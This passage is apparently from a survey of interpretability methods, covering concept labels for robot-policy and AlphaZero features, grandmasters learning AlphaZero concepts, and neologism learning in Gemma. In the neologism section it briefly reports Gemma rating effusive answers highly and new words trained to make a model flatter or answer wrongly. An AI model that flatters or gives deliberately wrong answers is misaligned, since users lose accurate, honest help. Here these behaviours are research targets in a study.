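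The concept list also limited what the method could explain. Ahmed and colleagues used the named latents to detect failing attempts and had a language model describe what went wrong. Detection worked well in most of the simulated tasks, but the descriptions matched the actual type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. They attribute the mismatches to stages of the task that the concepts don't cover.

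Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 SAEs on five robot policies and found latents for 79 concepts of motion, objects and space. They matched a latent to a concept if it was more active in tasks that involve the concept than in tasks that don't. But an object usually appears in the same place in these tasks, so a latent named "bowl" could represent either the bowl or its usual location.

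To find out what the policies used, the researchers recorded activations during one task and inserted them while the robot did another. With $\pi_{0.5}$, the robot followed the recorded task's path 99.6% of the time, even though it saw a different scene. They repeated the test on a physical arm after moving the object 10 to 15 centimeters. In all 50 trials, the gripper went to the object's old position and picked up whatever was there or closed on empty air. The effect was much weaker in two of the other policies, at 52% and 57%.

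The label "bowl" can be spurious even if every frame that activates the latent shows a bowl, because the latent may track the bowl's usual coordinates instead. CLIP would be especially likely to choose this label because the frame shows the bowl but not its coordinates. Testing the label requires moving the bowl and checking whether the latent still activates.

An SAE can also make an agent's features harder to follow over time. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents often switch on and off between nearly identical frames. The correlation between a feature's values in neighboring frames averaged 0.435 in the original image model and 0.277 in the SAE. Extra training that rewards similar values in neighboring frames raised the SAE's correlation to as much as 0.462, but the SAE then reconstructed the activations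 less accurately. In an agent, a labeled latent that switches off this way could suggest that the agent has lost track of an object its activations still represent.

### AlphaZero and a list of chess concepts

AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself without human games, is the agent studied most closely with a predefined concept list. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether its network represents concepts that people use. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. They took many from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose formulas score features such as material, mobility and king safety. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has two bishops or a piece is pinned.

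Each of the 20 layers they studied has 16,384 activations. For every concept and layer, they trained a linear model to predict the concept's value $c_n$ in position $n$ from the activations $z_n$:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(w^{\top} z_n + b - c_n\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert_1 + \lambda\lvert b\rvert$$

The penalty on $w$ limits how many activations the model relies on. The positions came from 100,000 human games, and most concepts had about 100,000 training positions. McGrath and colleagues repeated this for versions of the network saved during training, which showed when each concept appeared.

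The study used two controls. The first trained the same kind of model to predict the concept directly from the board, to check that the network adds something. The second trained it to predict random numbers from a layer's activations, to check that a layer with so many activations can't fit just anything. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's layers than from the board, so the network had computed something related to them. A second training run gave very similar results.

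McGrath and colleagues also used the human concepts to describe how AlphaZero judges positions. They used these concepts alone to predict its estimate of who will win. Material was by far the most important concept early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

These labels are more trustworthy than CLIP's because a program computes them exactly from the position. Unlike CLIP-Dissect, the method starts with a concept and checks whether a layer contains it, so it doesn't have to give every neuron a word. But McGrath and colleagues point out that it can't show that AlphaZero uses a concept, because the evidence is only a correlation. They also studied the network without the search AlphaZero uses to look ahead, so the test doesn't cover possible future moves that exist only in the search.

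The predictions were often incomplete. AlphaZero may represent king safety somewhat differently from Stockfish's formula, or in a form that a linear model can't recover. In either case, the list of concepts can't be used to find out what else the network represents. The researchers therefore also split the activations into recurring patterns without using any concepts, and found some related to the choice of move.

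Later chess studies still use concept lists but combine them with learned features. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Maia-2, a model of how people of different skill levels play, and used 93 labeled concepts to check whether the latents captured the structure of chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) interprets each feature from the squares that activate it most, then tests the interpretation with rules that a program can check. Three chess players also rated how consistent the features were.

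*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) doesn't use a predefined list of concepts. It connects the chess network Leela to a small language model, which learns to describe positions and possible moves in free-form text. These explanations can be much longer than a label, but they are still in human language, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found that AlphaZero's games contain features that human games lack.

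## Can a concept that has no word be named?

Some concepts that have no word of their own can be expressed by a phrase, as "high-low frequency detector" does for some of InceptionV1's neurons. Others may be ones that people can learn only from examples, the way chess players learn to recognize a promising position. Still others may be beyond what people can learn at all. Hewitt and colleagues mention adversarial examples as a possible example of this last kind. These are inputs with changes that mean nothing to a person but alter a network's output.

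A longer vocabulary helps only in the first case, whether the added entries are combinations of words or, as in LINE, phrases from a language model. In the other two cases, no phrase in the vocabulary would let a reader understand what the unit represents.

### A low score isn't evidence of novelty

A unit's best word may score badly because the unit represents a novel concept, but noise, a mixture of ordinary concepts or a gap in CLIP can also lower the score.

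The score can't separate these causes. Suppose, as an idealization, that 20,000 word embeddings point in random directions in a 512-dimensional space. A meaningless vector would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.18 with the closest word, because there are so many words. A unit that mixes 30 unrelated concepts equally would also reach about 0.18 with each of them, and a unit with a novel concept could get the same score.

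Each alternative needs its own check. If a unit is noise, its top images from a second probe set shouldn't resemble those from the first. If it is a mixture, its top images should fall into groups that people can name separately. If CLIP is the problem, labels from another source, such as a simulator, may fit better.

Fitting a sum of words to the unit is a weaker check, because a close fit doesn't show that the words describe the unit. *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) searches for words that account for the part of a classifier that a given list leaves unexplained. It notes that unlimited combinations of vectors could reconstruct that part, and that most of them aren't interpretable.

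A high score doesn't rule out novelty either. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a language model neuron that OpenAI researchers called the "sentiment neuron" because its activation tracked how positive a text was. They expect it to differ systematically from the human idea of sentiment, in ways the familiar label makes easy to overlook.

### Finding concepts that human chess games lack

The most direct evidence on the second case comes from AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues showed that many human chess concepts can be predicted from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues later looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

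They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task, and represent it as a direction $v$ in one layer of the network. To find one without labels, they compare two lines of play from AlphaZero's search: the line it prefers and a worse one it considered. Let $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ be the layer's activations $t$ moves into the two lines. The direction is the solution of

$$\min_v \; \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \;\text{ for all } t \le T$$

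The conditions require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. Minimizing the sum of absolute values keeps most entries of $v$ at zero. As printed, the formula allows an all-zero $v$, so the actual computation presumably requires a positive gap.

Suppose there are three neurons, and the preferred line's activations exceed the other line's by (2, 1, 0) after one move and by (2, −1, 1) after two. If the difference along $v$ must be at least 1 both times, the solution with the smallest L1 norm is $v = (0.5, 0, 0)$. It uses only the first neuron, which is more active in the preferred line after both moves.

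Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for plans that aim to prevent something. They also add worse lines that branch off at later moves, which leaves fewer directions that satisfy every condition. They ignore pairs of lines that scored about equally in the search, since the choice between those may be arbitrary.

The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* tested the optimization on concepts that people had already labeled. These concerned single positions or known strategic themes, so the test doesn't fully cover the search for new concepts. In the layer that supplied many of the later concepts, the conditions held on new positions 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces are present, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts.

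### Filtering for concepts that are new and learnable

Most directions found this way are either familiar or specific to one position. Schut and colleagues started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 points apart, chose different best moves, and then applied two filters.

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each direction, they collect positions where the conditions hold, called prototypes, and split them into a training set and a test set. The student is the most recent version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the final version on less than 20% of the prototypes. They train it on the training set to imitate the final version's moves, then measure how often the two agree on the test set. As a control, they train another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. For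 some of the concepts that passed, 50 epochs of training on a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that AlphaZero had taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps to reach through self-play.

The second filter measures novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. In the layer mentioned above, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for the human games, although the board positions themselves spanned slightly fewer (728 against 730). They then took the $k$ main directions of each set, $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero and $u_i^h$ for humans, and measured how well each set could reconstruct the concept:

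$$\min_{\beta}\Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Bigr\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Bigr\rVert^2$$

A positive value means the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept better. A concept passed only if the value was positive for every $k$ tested. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters.

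The novelty score is objective, but it compares games rather than what players understand, so a concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could count as novel. AlphaZero also learned from its own games, and that alone may lead its layers to represent positions from those games in more detail.

### What the grandmasters learned

All four participants had held world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

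| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply an ordinary standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts, so the gain is less certain than they report.

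One concept shows what the participants had to learn. In its first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the cover around the opponent's king, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness let AlphaZero give up the queen several moves later for a lasting advantage. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterward.

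Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces, but warn that this description may not capture its depth. They also relate it to concepts that people have labeled, and find links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links give a reader some idea of the concept, but nobody could find AlphaZero's move from them. They add that any description will resemble known concepts because words are tied to existing ideas, and that a truly novel concept may need a new term.

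The study had a control group for the network students but not for the grandmasters, none of whom solved new puzzles after studying unrelated positions. Seeing a dozen surprising solutions might prompt anyone to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think top players are less susceptible because they routinely search for such moves. The new puzzles could also have been easier by chance. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

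The failures are hard to interpret. For one concept, about valuing space over material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another puzzle afterward. The preprint suggests that the concept may be inherently difficult and require more examples. Four puzzles and limited time are not enough to show that humans can't learn a concept.

### The argument for coining words

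The grandmasters learned without new words, but Hewitt and colleagues argue that people would still need them. They treat interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines with different concepts. A good word has a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never apply, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys little. Words also combine, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new word for the sentiment neuron would also remind researchers that they don't yet know what it represents.

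They accept that a new word lets people refer to a concept but doesn't make them understand it. They also expect new words to succeed only for concepts just beyond what people already know, which is why they consider chess champions suitable students of AlphaZero.

To show how coining might work, they trained new words in Gemma, a language model from Google. They add a word $w$ to the model's vocabulary and insert it into ordinary prompts. Each prompt $x$ has a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. Training changes only the new word's embedding $E_w$ and leaves the rest of the model as it was:

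$$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\bigr]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model favors the preferred response. If nobody uses the new word, the model behaves exactly as before.

In the first experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 400-600 words". Many of Gemma's responses to the test prompts then met the length requirements, whereas none did without the new word.

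The second experiment taught Gemma a new word for diversity. A stronger model wrote a series of different answers to each question, and the training data ranked each answer above the one before it. Gemma was then asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within 10 tries 69% of the time, but Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20% after 100 tries. Adding the new word to the prompt made its guesses much more varied.

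Both experiments teach a human concept to a machine. A third works in the opposite direction, which is the one interpretability needs. Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word for answers it rated highly. Requests for "extremely" good answers, using the new word, got an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. The answers suggested that Gemma gives high ratings to effusive language and low ratings to refusals. The new word produced these examples, but people had to read them and describe the pattern in ordinary English.

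### When a model describes its new word

The later work gives the model a larger role. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven kinds of answers in a newer Gemma and then asked the model what each word meant. A second model condensed Gemma's answers to 12 such questions into one description. To test it, the researchers put the description into the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation, and score it by the share of the gap closed:

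$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{base score}}{\text{training data score} - \text{base score}}$$

For example, ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers 1.2. If a prompt brings the average down to 15.8, it closes 27.1 of the 41.7-sentence gap, or 65%. Values above 100% mean the answers went further than the training data.

| Kind of answer | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
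|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions do nearly as well as the new words on average, even though the training never included a description. But a description can pass this test without helping a person understand the concept. The one for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, which produces wrong answers but doesn't match the training answers.

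Synonyms can be even more misleading. When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" shortened its answers to the 15.8 sentences in the example above. It also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it changes models' behavior in a way that people wouldn't expect from the word.

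All seven concepts belong to the first case, since the researchers produced the training answers by describing each concept to another model. In a further experiment, closer to the second case, they trained a word for answers that Gemini considers more probable than a reference answer, a pattern that is easy to define but hard to recognize. The model gave such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The model learned the pattern from many examples, but the experiment didn't test whether people could.

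A plain instruction may be enough for concepts that a phrase can express. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared new words with the written instructions that had produced the training data. For answers under 50 words, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. When a prompt contained both new words, the gap closed for child-friendly answers fell to 23.4%.

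### Adding a pseudo-word to CLIP's vocabulary

A similar technique could extend the lists that CLIP-based methods use. In textual inversion, a few example images define a new entry, called a pseudo-word. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced it for image generators. They take three to five images of something, such as a particular toy, and insert a placeholder into captions such as "A photo of S*". They then search for the embedding $v$ of the placeholder that best helps the generator reconstruct the images:

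$$v_* = \arg\min_{v} \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_\theta(y)) \bigr\rVert_2^2\Bigr]$$

Here $z_t$ is an encoded image with noise $\epsilon$ added at step $t$, and $c_\theta(y)$ is the encoded caption, which contains $v$. The generator $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise. Only $v$ changes during training, which took about two hours per concept. The pseudo-word can then be used in new prompts, such as "an oil painting of S*", although the generator failed to place two such concepts side by side.

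Cohen, Gal and colleagues (2022), in *This is my unicorn, Fluffy*, had already done something similar with CLIP itself. A trained network turns the example images into a first guess at the word's embedding. Further training moves CLIP's embedding of "A photo of a [concept]" toward the average embedding $\bar z$ of the images and away from the embedding $\eta$ of the general type, such as "skirt". If $\hat z$ is the embedding of the caption, the loss is

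$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(\bar z, \hat z)}}{e^{\cos(\bar z, \hat z)} + 2\,e^{\cos(\eta, \hat z)}}$$

The new words were tested by using them to search for images of the same object. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct image, so always ranking it first gives 100% and always ranking it second gives 50%. For objects in videos, the new word scored 53.4% and the name of the object's type scored 21.5%. For fashion items, the scores were 19.4% and 4.2%. *Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval with Textual Inversion* (2023) speeds up the process by training a network on unlabeled images to predict a pseudo-word in a single step.

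One could apply this to a neuron by learning a pseudo-word from its top images and adding it to the vocabulary. The matrix $P$ would gain one column, and CLIP-Dissect could assign the new entry like any other. The pseudo-word would need to be tested on other images, because a word fitted to the top images will match them.

A pseudo-word can add a concept that the list lacks, but not one that CLIP can't represent. A pseudo-word couldn't distinguish the identical pictures in the earlier pendulum example. Cohen and colleagues note that their pseudo-words inherit CLIP's weaknesses, such as its difficulty with spatial relations.

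### Whether the new name informs anyone

"S*" helps CLIP find the feature, but a reader still has to learn what it means, just as with "neuron 212".

A learned embedding can be named by the real words closest to it, but these can be misleading. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) examined learned embeddings that prepare a language model for a task. The five words closest to each embedding usually had related meanings, but the sequences as a whole were hard to interpret. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) found that a learned prompt can solve one task, with accuracy within 2% of the best prompt, while its closest words describe a different or even contradictory task. Both studies used language models, so the problem may be smaller for a CLIP pseudo-word learned from images, but its closest words still need a separate test before they can be trusted.

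Examples often convey a concept better than a description does. Gal and colleagues asked people to describe objects well enough for an artist to recreate them, in up to 12 or up to 30 words. Images generated from these captions missed details that the pseudo-word captured, such as the color pattern of a teapot. A mug shaped like a skull was especially hard to describe. A human artist might do better than the generator with the same captions. Still, anyone can recognize the mug after seeing a few photos, and a generator can use the pseudo-word to produce more pictures for a person to study.

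This supports the opposing view that descriptions, examples and tests can convey most concepts without new words. The grandmasters improved by studying solved positions, and the InceptionV1 researchers named high-low frequency detectors only after looking at examples of them. Hewitt and colleagues object that long descriptions are clumsy, which is a good reason to coin a word once a concept is understood, but doesn't show that the word produces the understanding. An unfamiliar label discourages people from assuming too much about a unit, but a number would do that equally well.

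### Predicting new cases

A name succeeds if a person who has learned it can predict which new images activate the unit. To test this, one could teach people the name with a description, examples or both, and then ask them which images in a new set activate the unit. The images that don't activate it should include near misses, such as a photo with the same background as an activating image but without the suspected feature. Otherwise people could pass the test with only a vague idea of the concept.

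Most units are inactive on most images, so someone who always answers "inactive" could be right 99% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the success rates on active and inactive images. If a person recognizes 17 of 20 active images and 14 of 20 inactive ones, the balanced accuracy is (85% + 70%)/2, or 77.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. A second group should see only the closest existing word. If they do as well as the first group, the unit didn't need a new name.

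None of the studies above ran this test. Schut and colleagues came closest, because their grandmasters had to choose moves in positions they hadn't seen. But every test puzzle was an example of one of the concepts, so they never had to judge whether a concept was present. Plug-in evaluation measures how a description affects a model. "Lack" does fairly well on it, but a person would be unlikely to guess from that word that the answers will be short.

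The test also helps sort concepts into the three cases. If a phrase alone lets people predict the unit's activations, the concept belongs to the first case. If the phrase isn't enough but examples are, it belongs to the second. If neither is enough, the concept may belong to the third, though an expert, a better teacher or more examples might still change the result. The failure is stronger evidence for the third case if another network has learned the concept from the same examples, because they then contain enough information for at least one kind of learner. Schut and colleagues required this before they showed any puzzle to a grandmaster.
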